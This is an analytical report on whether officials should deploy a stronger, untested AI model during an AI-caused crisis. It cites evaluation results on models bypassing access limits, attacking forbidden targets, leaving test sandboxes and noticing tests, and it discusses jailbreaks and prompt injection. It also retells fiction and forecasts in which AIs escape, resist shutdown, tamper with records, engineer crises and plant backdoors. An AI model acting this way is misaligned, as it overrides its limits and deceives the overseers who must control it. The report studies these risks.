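# Deploying an untested stronger AI to counter an AI-caused emergency

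## What does it mean to answer an AI emergency with a stronger, untested AI?

Emergency deployment means using an AI model before its developer has finished testing it for safety, because a crisis seems to leave no time for the tests. In the case considered here, AI has caused the crisis or made it worse. For example, a system may have escaped human control, or criminals or a hostile government may be using one in an attack. Officials conclude that only a more capable model can deal with the crisis, and the only one they can get hasn't been fully tested.

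In a hypothetical case, AI agents (programs that use AI models to carry out long tasks with little supervision) begin one evening to spread through the networks of hospitals and power companies, though nobody told them to. Technicians clear them out of one hospital and find them in two more. A company tells the government that it has a new model, much stronger than anything on sale, that could probably hunt the agents down. The model's safety tests need another three weeks, but a minister must decide that night whether to use it.

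The argument for saying yes consists of five claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The threat is an AI.
2. People, with the tools they already have, are too slow to stop it.
3. A more capable model would succeed.
4. There is no time to test that model.
5. Waiting is worse than the risk that the model brings.

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. If technicians are too slow, a faster tool is needed, but an older model that has passed its tests is fast too. So "the tools they already have" must include every tested AI model, or the second claim proves very little. The fifth claim is a comparison, so the minister doesn't need the new model to be safe, only less dangerous than another three weeks of the agents. Deploying the new model stops being worthwhile when its own chance of causing a catastrophe reaches some break-even level.

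The agents in the story are rogue AIs, meaning AI systems that act outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. They may well be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims other than the ones those people intended. A loss of control is the event in which people can no longer direct, limit or stop such a system, but published definitions differ in a way that matters to the minister. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a stricter definition, in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the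 system does.

The institute also offers a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, incidents are widespread, with measurable harm and signs that the system is hiding what it does. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways of containing the system remain. The argument for emergency deployment applies to level 5, since its second claim is that ordinary remedies have failed. But the two levels could look much alike on the first night of a crisis. The minister could not rely on an established threshold either, because Somani and colleagues found no clear ones for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

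### What the minister would skip

Safety testing covers what harm a model could do, whether it follows instructions and limits, and whether its safeguards hold. Developers publish the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out in September with the most capable model the company had broadly released, includes all the main kinds of test.

Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 22 hacking challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI's internal systems use to run code and control network traffic. Astra solved ten, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, at which a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and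 exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is awkward for the minister, because the skill that would let a model chase rogue agents through a power company's network is much the same skill that would make the model hard to stop if it went wrong.

Other tests measure whether the model obeys limits. OpenAI put its models in simulated office work where they met barriers such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, looked for a way round in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra controls it uses in practice. In a second experiment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, many of them close to impossible, and planted next to each one an easier target that the model was not allowed to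 attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. This experiment is closer to the minister's problem, because an emergency also involves a very hard task, honest attempts that keep failing, and a forbidden shortcut. However, OpenAI warns that a score of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about anything else.

Testers also check a model's safeguards, the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what it will do once deployed. They try to get past them with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Safeguard testing matters even if only a few vetted officials will use the model, because it also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material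 that the model reads. A rogue AI could do that to the model sent to stop it. The testing firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 such attacks against Astra. With 15 attempts at each scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

Finally, people outside the company examine the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A minister who sends a model into a hospital network without testing it gets no pass-or-fail verdict, and also doesn't learn things like how to word its instructions.

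Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

### How long the tests take

Apollo had only three days, which is fairly normal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days, and that in practice they get days rather than weeks. The blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the published figures for individual models. An AI model did most of the collecting and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the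 list may contain small errors.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | three working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | eight days | miclchen |
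| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | three days | OpenAI |

Official guidance calls for more time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

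Testing takes weeks because preparing the tests and acting on their results take longer than running them. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether Claude Opus 5 could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it capped each attempt at twelve hours, according to its *System Card* (2026). Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, debug them, adapt them and run them again, and that hurried evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. miclchen notes that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. When a test finds a fault, someone has to fix it and test again.

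"Untested" is usually a matter of degree. Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house and generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training, so a model three weeks from release has probably been through a good deal of testing already. In the United States, the government's testing centre, CAISI, may also have examined it, since CAISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes. The fourth claim, that there is no time to test, is also vaguer than it sounds. No outside evaluation in the table took longer than three weeks, and several took eight days or less. A crisis that leaves no time for a three-week evaluation might still allow a shorter one, so the minister should ask which tests remain before accepting that there is no time for any.

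### Four decisions that look alike

Deploying an untested AI means using a model whose normal safety testing was skipped or left unfinished. Using the model only inside the company still counts as deployment. After an incident with its own agents in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model of Astra's class must pass before staff may use it internally.

A government might instead give defenders a tested model that the public cannot use, as companies already do. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders, and Futurum Group's note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists three such programmes for cyber defence: OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Glasswing and Google's vetted access to Flash Cyber. In these cases the developer limits access because its tests showed how strong the model is, and an untested model has no such results.

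The government might instead ask a company to remove safeguards from a model already in use. Developers keep versions for this, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" model, which has no safeguards. They can also loosen one restriction and leave the rest. With Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic began to let every user search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps people fixing their own software, but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. It had measured the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, so it knew roughly what it was making available to users. The main new danger of removing safeguards is that people will misuse the model.

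The last of the four is to give a model more autonomy by dropping the rule that it must ask before it acts. OpenAI tested the effect of this rule in simulated office tasks that it made deliberately confusing. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the rule and 8.0% with it. For Astra the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. Without testing the new model, the minister cannot tell whether dropping the rule would more than double its rate of unwanted outcomes, as with Sol, or barely change it, as with Astra.

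In a real emergency, these choices would tend to arise together. A model that must act faster than rogue agents can't wait for approval at every step, and one that must break into infected machines can't refuse to hack. The minister may therefore agree to run an untested model with its safeguards off and nobody approving its actions, while thinking the question is only about three weeks of tests. If any one of the milder choices would stop the agents, the second claim is false and the case for the untested model fails.

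### Three sources of crisis

The invented case involves an escaped AI, which suits the argument best because there is nobody to arrest, bribe or threaten, and the first claim is true without qualification. Such escapes have been hypothetical for most of the time people have discussed them. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that, unlike with malicious use, there was not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. That judgement looks dated now that AI agents have breached real organisations in 2026. But an escape is also a reason to doubt the stronger AI. If the escaped agents came from a model that had passed its tests, the tests missed something, and the minister is about to rely on a model that has passed fewer.

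Suppose instead that people are behind the attack and the AI, which need not be misaligned, is doing what they told it to. Police can then go after the attackers' servers and bank accounts and threaten them with prison. If the attackers rent their AI from a company, the company can close their account. This doesn't work if they use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. Even then, they are probably using a model weaker than the best, because the leading developers hold back their most capable cyber models. Futurum Group describes what businesses can buy off the shelf as a step behind what the developers know their models can do. Defenders may therefore already have a stronger model that has passed its tests, so the third claim could be true without supporting the deployment of an untested one.

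A rival state's system is the hardest of the three to reason about, because the emergency may not have happened yet. Officials may fear that another government is about to get or use an AI that theirs can't match. Their estimate of the harm from waiting then depends on a guess about that government's intentions, whereas in the hospital case it depends on damage that anyone can see. The deadline is also less strict, since a race that runs over months usually leaves time for three weeks of testing. Unlike a rogue program, a rival government can negotiate, back down, or respond to the deployment of an untested model by rushing its own into service.

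All three might look the same from inside the hospital on the first night, with unfamiliar agents on the network and nothing to show who or what is behind them. If the minister assumes a rogue AI but the agents belong to another state, the government will have used an untested hacking system against that state's machines, and that state may well take it for an attack.

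## Which scenarios include this decision, and what do they assume?

In the film *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), officials misread an attack in roughly this way. A computer virus is spreading through servers worldwide, and the American armed forces are losing the use of their networks. Lieutenant General Robert Brewster runs the programme developing Skynet, an AI for controlling military systems. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, presses him to connect Skynet to those networks to destroy the virus. Brewster objects that Skynet isn't ready, then gives way. He doesn't realise that the virus is Skynet, which has become conscious and spread itself across the internet. Skynet starts a nuclear war, and the people trying to destroy its core find that it has none, because it is software running on computers everywhere.

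The Chairman argues that his existing tools are failing, that Skynet would work, that there is no time to finish preparing it, and that leaving the armed forces blind seems worse than the risk. This is nearly the whole argument for emergency deployment, except that he doesn't know the threat is an AI. He asks whether Brewster will be in control of Skynet, and Brewster says yes, though he has just said that the system isn't ready.

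In the third season of the American television series *Person of Interest* (2013–14), a private intelligence company called Decima Technologies wants the government's surveillance data for Samaritan, an AI that searches such data for threats. At first a senator allows only a one-day trial in New York. Decima then stages a bombing, and the public blames Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group that Decima secretly created. The senator then lets Samaritan have the data. The plot resembles this decision but doesn't fully match it, because the supposed attackers are people and nobody needs a stronger AI to fight another AI.

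In both stories, the AI offered as the remedy, or someone allied with it, engineered the crisis. In the honest version of the decision, the crisis has a separate cause. For example, the agents in the hospital networks have no connection to the company's new model. This matters because in an engineered crisis, the party that wants the model switched on also controls how bad waiting looks.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and includes a story about a slower engineered crisis. An escaped AI called Sable arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer. People turn to AI to design treatments and give it more and more computing power, without knowing that an AI made the disease. This story also doesn't quite include the decision, because no official approves an untested model on a single night.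 But people could make much the same decision over months, while seeing each step as part of treating the disease.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a story by Joshua Clymer (2025), an AI named U3 releases engineered germs in 30 major cities, then offers the survivors vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. The survivors know what they are surrendering to, so U3 relies on their desperation and doesn't need to deceive them about the cure.

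### Escaped AIs in the written forecasts

*AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast written as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds a series of increasingly strong models. By autumn 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is misaligned and tries to hide its misalignment. The forecast's own summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a best guess informed by trends, wargames and expert feedback. Other writers have since changed a few of its assumptions and worked out what would follow.

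*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) assumes that AIs begin copying themselves across rented computers in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open-weight model. About 100,000 copies are running by November. About 70% of them exist to make money, 20% are fighting cyberwars for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are trying to do harm.

In this scenario, governments set up teams to track the rogue AI copies and begin to monitor computing power, while the leading AI companies help to shut down the most harmful copies. The companies' existing models are well ahead of the rogue AIs, so the defenders don't need to use an untested, stronger one. Nobody engineered the crisis to win approval for such a model.

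The scenario comes closer to emergency deployment in February 2027. After China steals Agent-2, a much stronger model, the US government steps up its cyberattacks and lets its own copies of Agent-2 operate autonomously. Some of these copies rent computing power from commercial providers. At one provider, somebody notices the unusual workload, copies the model's files and sells access to them on the dark web. Other people use jailbreaks to get copies of Agent-2 to hand over their files. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. It replaces most of the older rogue AIs as the total number of rogue AIs grows to about a million, and a terrorist group starts using it to develop a biological weapon.

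This scenario comes close to the decision but doesn't quite include it, because Washington is responding to a rival state with the same model that the rival has just stolen. Still, the damage doesn't depend on Agent-2 having aims of its own, since using it on other people's computers was enough for criminals to get hold of it. A minister who deploys a new model in a hospital's network takes a similar risk, even if the model does exactly what it should.

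In October, Agent-4 recognises that OpenBrain is about to replace it with a safer model, and escapes. Ånestrand discussed this escape in an earlier post comparing several stories about escaped AIs. He wrote that governments might agree to pause development until they had dealt with Agent-4, or might speed up development to create smarter AIs that could deal with it. He also thought OpenBrain would probably send out modified copies of Agent-4 to hunt the escaped ones, which would mean relying on a version of the system that had just deceived the company.

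In the finished timeline, the United States and China jointly develop a stronger AI, Consensus-1, which is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). They also introduce secure hardware to deny rogue AIs computing power. Agent-4 has meanwhile been developing a successor, Agent-5, which accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space. The emergency is real and the outcome is fairly good, but the scenario doesn't quite match the decision in this report because the two governments have months to build their model, rather than one night. The outcome also depends heavily on Ånestrand's assumption that Consensus-1 is aligned, which real officials would have to test.

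In *Scale was all we needed at first*, a short story set around New Year 2025 and written about a year earlier, nobody suggests deploying a stronger AI. Google DeepMind's most advanced model escapes over a December weekend and runs itself in at least seven Google data centres. Scams, threats and attacks on public infrastructure follow. DeepMind works to disable the model, and hundreds of its staff call on other companies to pause and help governments contain it. The US government creates a Superintelligence Defense Initiative. The story ends just after a scientist briefs the initiative's director, when the AI, which calls itself ALICE, phones the president with demands. The officials could hardly have deployed a stronger AI, since the escaped model was apparently the strongest in the world.

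### Both versions in one scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is another variation on *AI 2027*, and the *AI 2027* team helped shape it. The author's two main changes are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the best model from a rival company, Elaris Labs, to test each other. Over a week the two models run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the government's experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down. Elara-3 keeps running under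 very strict controls while the experts continue to examine it.

By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has helped improve China's leading model. Washington knows only that China has suddenly pulled ahead. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy with each round of tests, but before testing is finished, the president decides there is no more time to deliberate. The president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris, and more than 300,000 automated researchers start work on improving Elara-3.

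Of the written forecasts here, this one comes closest to the minister's decision. Officials face a threat from one AI and bet on another whose tests aren't finished, because they don't have time to wait. This is the honest version of the decision, since Elara-3 played no part in causing the crisis. It turns out well because Elara-3 really is aligned. The president doesn't give up on testing, though, and Elaris spends a fifth of its computing power on alignment and control.

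Meanwhile Agent-4 engineers a crisis to get more power from other governments. It publishes its files and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them resist American dominance and promising that they can switch it off whenever they like. It also helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, because it expects desperate governments to give it more control. Some governments use Agent-4 for policing and cyberdefence, and crime falls sharply. Many later let it choose targets for their drones and missiles, and it hides back doors in the military software of those that don't. These leaders can all read the published part of the American test report, but they distrust the country that wrote it, and Agent-4 has told them that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American interests.

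The scenario ends with a third deployment. In December, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, push the world towards war and then offer Elara-3 a deal. The three of them will design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty limiting AI development. It will also enforce a secret agreement that gives half of outer space to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and the remaining quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House accepts because it sees no other way forward. Most other governments know only about the treaty. They adopt Consensus-1 and avoid a war.

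| Scenario and remedy | Who caused the crisis | Who proposes the remedy | How far it was tested | Engineered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 3*: Skynet | Skynet, taken for a virus | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Not ready, according to its own director | Yes | Nuclear war |
| *Person of Interest*: Samaritan (near miss) | Decima, which frames Vigilance | Decima | One-day trial | Yes | Samaritan gets the government's data |
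| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: AI-designed cures (near miss) | Sable | People seeking treatment | No decisive test | Yes | AI gains power, and humanity dies |
| Ånestrand: Agent-2 (near miss) | China, by stealing Agent-2 | US government | Not specified | No | Agent-2 leaks and rogue AIs multiply |
| Ånestrand: Consensus-1 (near miss) | Agent-4, by escaping | United States and China | Described as aligned | No | Settlement with Agent-5 |
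| *Scale was all we needed at first* (near miss) | ALICE | Nobody | No remedy to test | No | Open ending |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*: Elara-3 | China's model, with secret help from Agent-4 | US president | Several weeks, unfinished | No | United States regains a narrow lead |
| Same scenario: Agent-4 abroad | Criminals and terrorists whom Agent-4 helps | Agent-4 | Judged probably misaligned | Yes | Agent-4 gains control of weapons |
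| Same scenario: Consensus-1 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 | The same two, with Elara-3 | No independent test described | Yes | Peace, but humans lose three-quarters of space |

### What the authors had to assume

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives the president an understandable reason for every step, which partly answers the objection that no sensible government would ever bet on a half-tested AI. But if a story has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance, even though every step looks plausible.

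*Scale was all we needed at first* comes with a note calling it hasty speculative fiction, most of whose guesses will probably prove wrong. No ALICE had appeared by January 2025, although one reader later remarked that many of the social predictions had come true while the technical ones lagged behind. As of early October 2026, no public report describes rogue AIs in anything close to the number that Ånestrand's timeline gives for November. That counts against his timing, but not necessarily against his account of how a model deployed in a hurry could leak.

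The decision comes up only if somebody has a model that could beat the escaped one. That depends on how close the leading companies are to each other. In *AI 2027*, a single company dominates the American race, so if its best model escaped, there would be nothing better to send after it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* gives OpenBrain two close rivals because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Even so, Elara-3 is weaker than Agent-4 when the president chooses it, and needs most of OpenBrain's computing power to catch up.

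For this decision to arise, officials must also notice the threat while they can still act. In Clymer's story and in Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* (2022), the AI escapes largely unnoticed, so nobody gets to make the decision. One reader of *Scale was all we needed at first* argued that we should expect this, because a superintelligent AI would cooperate until it could strike with overwhelming force. Another replied that AIs built on language models are consistently overconfident, which makes an early warning more likely. If the first reader is right, the minister's dilemma arises only with AIs that are strong enough to beat ordinary defences but not clever enough to wait.

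The author also decides whether the AI deployed as a remedy can be trusted. Elara-3 is aligned partly because the author assumed that alignment would be slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and the US government would respond somewhat more competently. The author tried two other endings and ran into problems with both. The author also thought the treaty could plausibly collapse and lead to world war, but kept the ending in which it holds, largely because that was easier to work out. Anyone who treats the story as evidence that betting on the second-best AI works is relying on those choices. A crisis exercise at least has human players, who can refuse to follow the course its designers intended.

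Finally, the author decides what else officials could do, and the stories are least reliable as guides on this point. One reader of *Scale was all we needed at first* asked why nobody shut down ALICE's data centres, and wondered whether the government had lacked the political will. Another thought that ALICE could have copied itself to tens or hundreds of millions of ordinary devices. In Gwern's story, governments try to lock down the internet, but only law-abiding companies comply. The lockdown causes a global recession, and most of the AI's networks keep running. Ånestrand rules out eliminating all the early rogue AIs because that would mean shutting down most data centres, which he considers economically unfeasible.

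In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028 to enforce a treaty. The economy suffers badly, but people get through it. The hostile AIs have agreed to the treaty, which makes the shutdown far easier to carry out than one against their will. According to the scenario, the enforcement measures work only because people invested in them beforehand.

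## What is the strongest case for deploying the untested model?

The minister deciding whether to deploy the new AI doesn't know whether it will behave safely, so the strongest argument for deploying it has to start from the dangers of waiting.

An adviser arguing for deployment might say that the agents have reached another hospital while everyone has been talking, and that technicians are still cleaning up the first. Three more weeks of tests would mean three more weeks of surgeons working without their patients' records. If this government holds back, another government or company will probably deploy its own model less carefully. The adviser would admit that the new model could cause a disaster, but she would argue that a disaster is more likely without it.

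Several people who write about AI risk have argued for parts of this, mostly on the way to other conclusions.

### Agents that work faster than technicians

Defenders can't respond to an attack they haven't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the three said they hadn't detected the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

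Technicians who do notice may find that cleaning one machine at a time doesn't work. Euronews (2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an American research group, had AI models break into computers, copy themselves onto them and use the copies to attack more machines. The researchers had planted the security flaws, so the experiment is weak evidence about well-defended networks. But hospitals have many old and badly defended computers, and wiping one achieves little if working copies are running on others.

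Attackers who use AI are getting faster too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, emphasizes that attackers are using AI at every stage of a break-in, which lets them work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources. It plays down the popular worry about AI producing hacking tools in bulk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no more misaligned than that one, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars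 in damage. In an earlier essay, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, he predicted that by about 2027 there would be enough computing power to run millions of AI instances, each working at superhuman speed. No team of technicians could keep up with that by hand.

Three days after the essay came out, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that many security experts doubt the botnet story. One common objection is that the best models are too big to spread like a virus. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest at hacking, couldn't feasibly copy itself around at present. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also look suspicious.

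This is a good reason to think the minister's crisis is unlikely, but it's less help to a minister who is already in one. It still suggests that agents able to spread through ordinary hospital computers would have to be fairly small, and so probably weaker than the tested models defenders already have.

### What waiting costs

Officials may feel responsible for whatever the new model does, because they switched it on, and much less responsible for what the agents do while officials wait. The adviser would say that this distinction makes no difference to a patient whose operation is cancelled. If the minister could have stopped the agents on Monday but waited until Friday, the minister is partly responsible for the harm done in between.

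Amodei has personal reasons to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, so his view implies that every year of slower progress harms people. He still concludes that companies must slow down enough to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done it, which is nearly the opposite of emergency deployment.

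He reaches this conclusion because he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The adviser could accept this and still disagree with him about the hospitals, because a company that slows down for a year can use the year for research, while a minister who waits during an attack gains a few days or weeks, and the agents keep spreading in that time. The decision then depends on how much anyone could learn about the model before acting and how much further the agents would spread.

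### Others who won't wait

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how competition could push people into relying on AI they don't understand. In the story, AI systems gradually take over factories, finance and defence, and work so fast and in such complicated ways that people can only judge them by results. People could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would give up its military power. Drones become so hard to trace to an owner that every city needs an automated defence, and drones steal, kidnap and extort in cities where that defence is missing or sloppy.

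The mayor of such a city would face a choice much like the minister's, and it's hard to blame a mayor who switches the defence on. But in Christiano's story, the AI systems have learned to make every report look good, and they eventually take over the sensors and cameras that people use to check on them. By then people are dead or powerless. People in the story test their systems constantly and don't skip tests to save time, but the tests stop being informative. Christiano wasn't predicting this. He wrote that he had made alignment somewhat harder than he expected it to be, and that the outcome was worse than he expected.

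The claim that rivals won't wait has some support from recent politics. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei published his September essay, President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei accepts part of the claim. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his second essay on the subject, from 30 November, where he rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But in the same essay he proposes independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails. He also suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, three or four times as long as the minister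 is being asked to wait.

People who race because others are racing also give the others a reason to race. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic tries to set an example of responsible behaviour while competing to build the most powerful AI, and he thinks it leads its competitors to copy both the responsible behaviour and the racing.

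Rivals give the minister less reason to deploy than the adviser suggests, because a rival company's launch next month won't make the agents spread faster tonight. It would matter more if another government were about to release its own untested model against the same agents, because the minister couldn't avoid that risk by waiting. Even then, adding a second untested model wouldn't remove the risk from the first.

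Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, compares developing powerful AI to a race in which everyone wants to be in front and a single mine could endanger all the runners (*Racing through a minefield*, 2022). A careful developer could cause a global catastrophe by going too fast, but going too slowly may let someone less careful cause one. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers and governments will together be strong enough to contain the careless ones. He expects them to need powerful AI for this, for instance to find and patch security holes before a dangerous system can use them.

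Karnofsky calls this defensive deployment and wants it done urgently, but only with systems that people have good reason to believe are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The adviser wants to deploy the model before people have that assurance. Karnofsky also doesn't think that competition excuses everything. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he strongly rejected the common view that AI developers would all like to slow down and race only because they feel forced to.

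Still, one of his footnotes contains the adviser's best argument in general form. In theory, he writes, you should deploy an AI system if not deploying it is riskier than deploying it. He adds that the necessary information is hard to get, and that people will find it easy to believe their own system is the safe one.

### A model of the decision

Karnofsky's rule is easy to express as arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the crisis ends in catastrophe if officials use only the means they already have. Let r be the share of that risk that the new model would remove if it were safe. Let q be the chance that the new model itself causes a catastrophe.

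If the new model is safe, the risk from the agents falls from p to p(1 − r), so the chance of escaping a catastrophe caused by the agents is 1 − p(1 − r). The chance of escaping one caused by the new model is 1 − q. To come through unharmed, people have to escape both. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of that is the product of the two numbers, which gives:

Risk after deployment = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))(1 − q)

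Suppose p is 0.30 and r is 0.5. Without the new model, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. A safe new model would halve that to 15%. The total risk after deployment is 1 − 0.85 × (1 − q). This is about 19% if q is 0.05, so the minister should deploy, but 32% if q is 0.20, so the minister should wait.

The break-even risk is the value of q at which the two choices are equally dangerous:

Break-even risk = pr ÷ (1 − p(1 − r))

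With these numbers, the break-even risk is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. So the adviser could admit that the new model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still be right to recommend it. The argument's greatest strength is that it can justify, in an emergency, a risk that would be horrifying in ordinary times. Someone who says "we can't deploy a model that might be catastrophic" is ignoring the 30% chance of catastrophe without it.

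The break-even risk changes a great deal with the other two numbers:

| Chance of catastrophe without the new model (p) | Model removes 20% of the risk | Model removes 50% | Model removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

A crisis with a 5% chance of catastrophe is already very serious, but even a new model that removed nearly all of that risk would need to have less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own to be worth deploying. The top row probably describes most of what people would call AI emergencies better than the bottom row does.

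All of these numbers are illustrative. No one has measured p, r or q for a real crisis, and experts can't yet say how likely such a crisis is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said of AI spreading by itself that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The minister can use the arithmetic to find out which facts would change the decision, but not to establish those facts.

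### Three days of testing

Besides deploying the new model or doing without it, the minister could test it quickly and then decide.

Suppose q is 0.10, so one in ten models of this kind would cause a catastrophe if deployed. Three days of tests catch 60% of those models, and officials withhold any that are caught. Meanwhile, p rises by one percentage point a day, from 30% to 33%, as the agents spread.

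If the minister deploys the model at once, the risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%. If the minister tests first, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome after three days | Chance of this outcome | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch a dangerous model, and officials withhold it | 6% | 33% | 1.98% |
| Tests miss a dangerous model, and officials deploy it | 4% | 100% | 4.00% |
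| The model is safe, and officials deploy it | 90% | 16.5% | 14.85% |

The total is about 20.8%, so testing first is better by nearly three percentage points. Testing removes about four points by keeping some dangerous models out of use, and the delay adds back a bit more than one point because a safe model arrives late.

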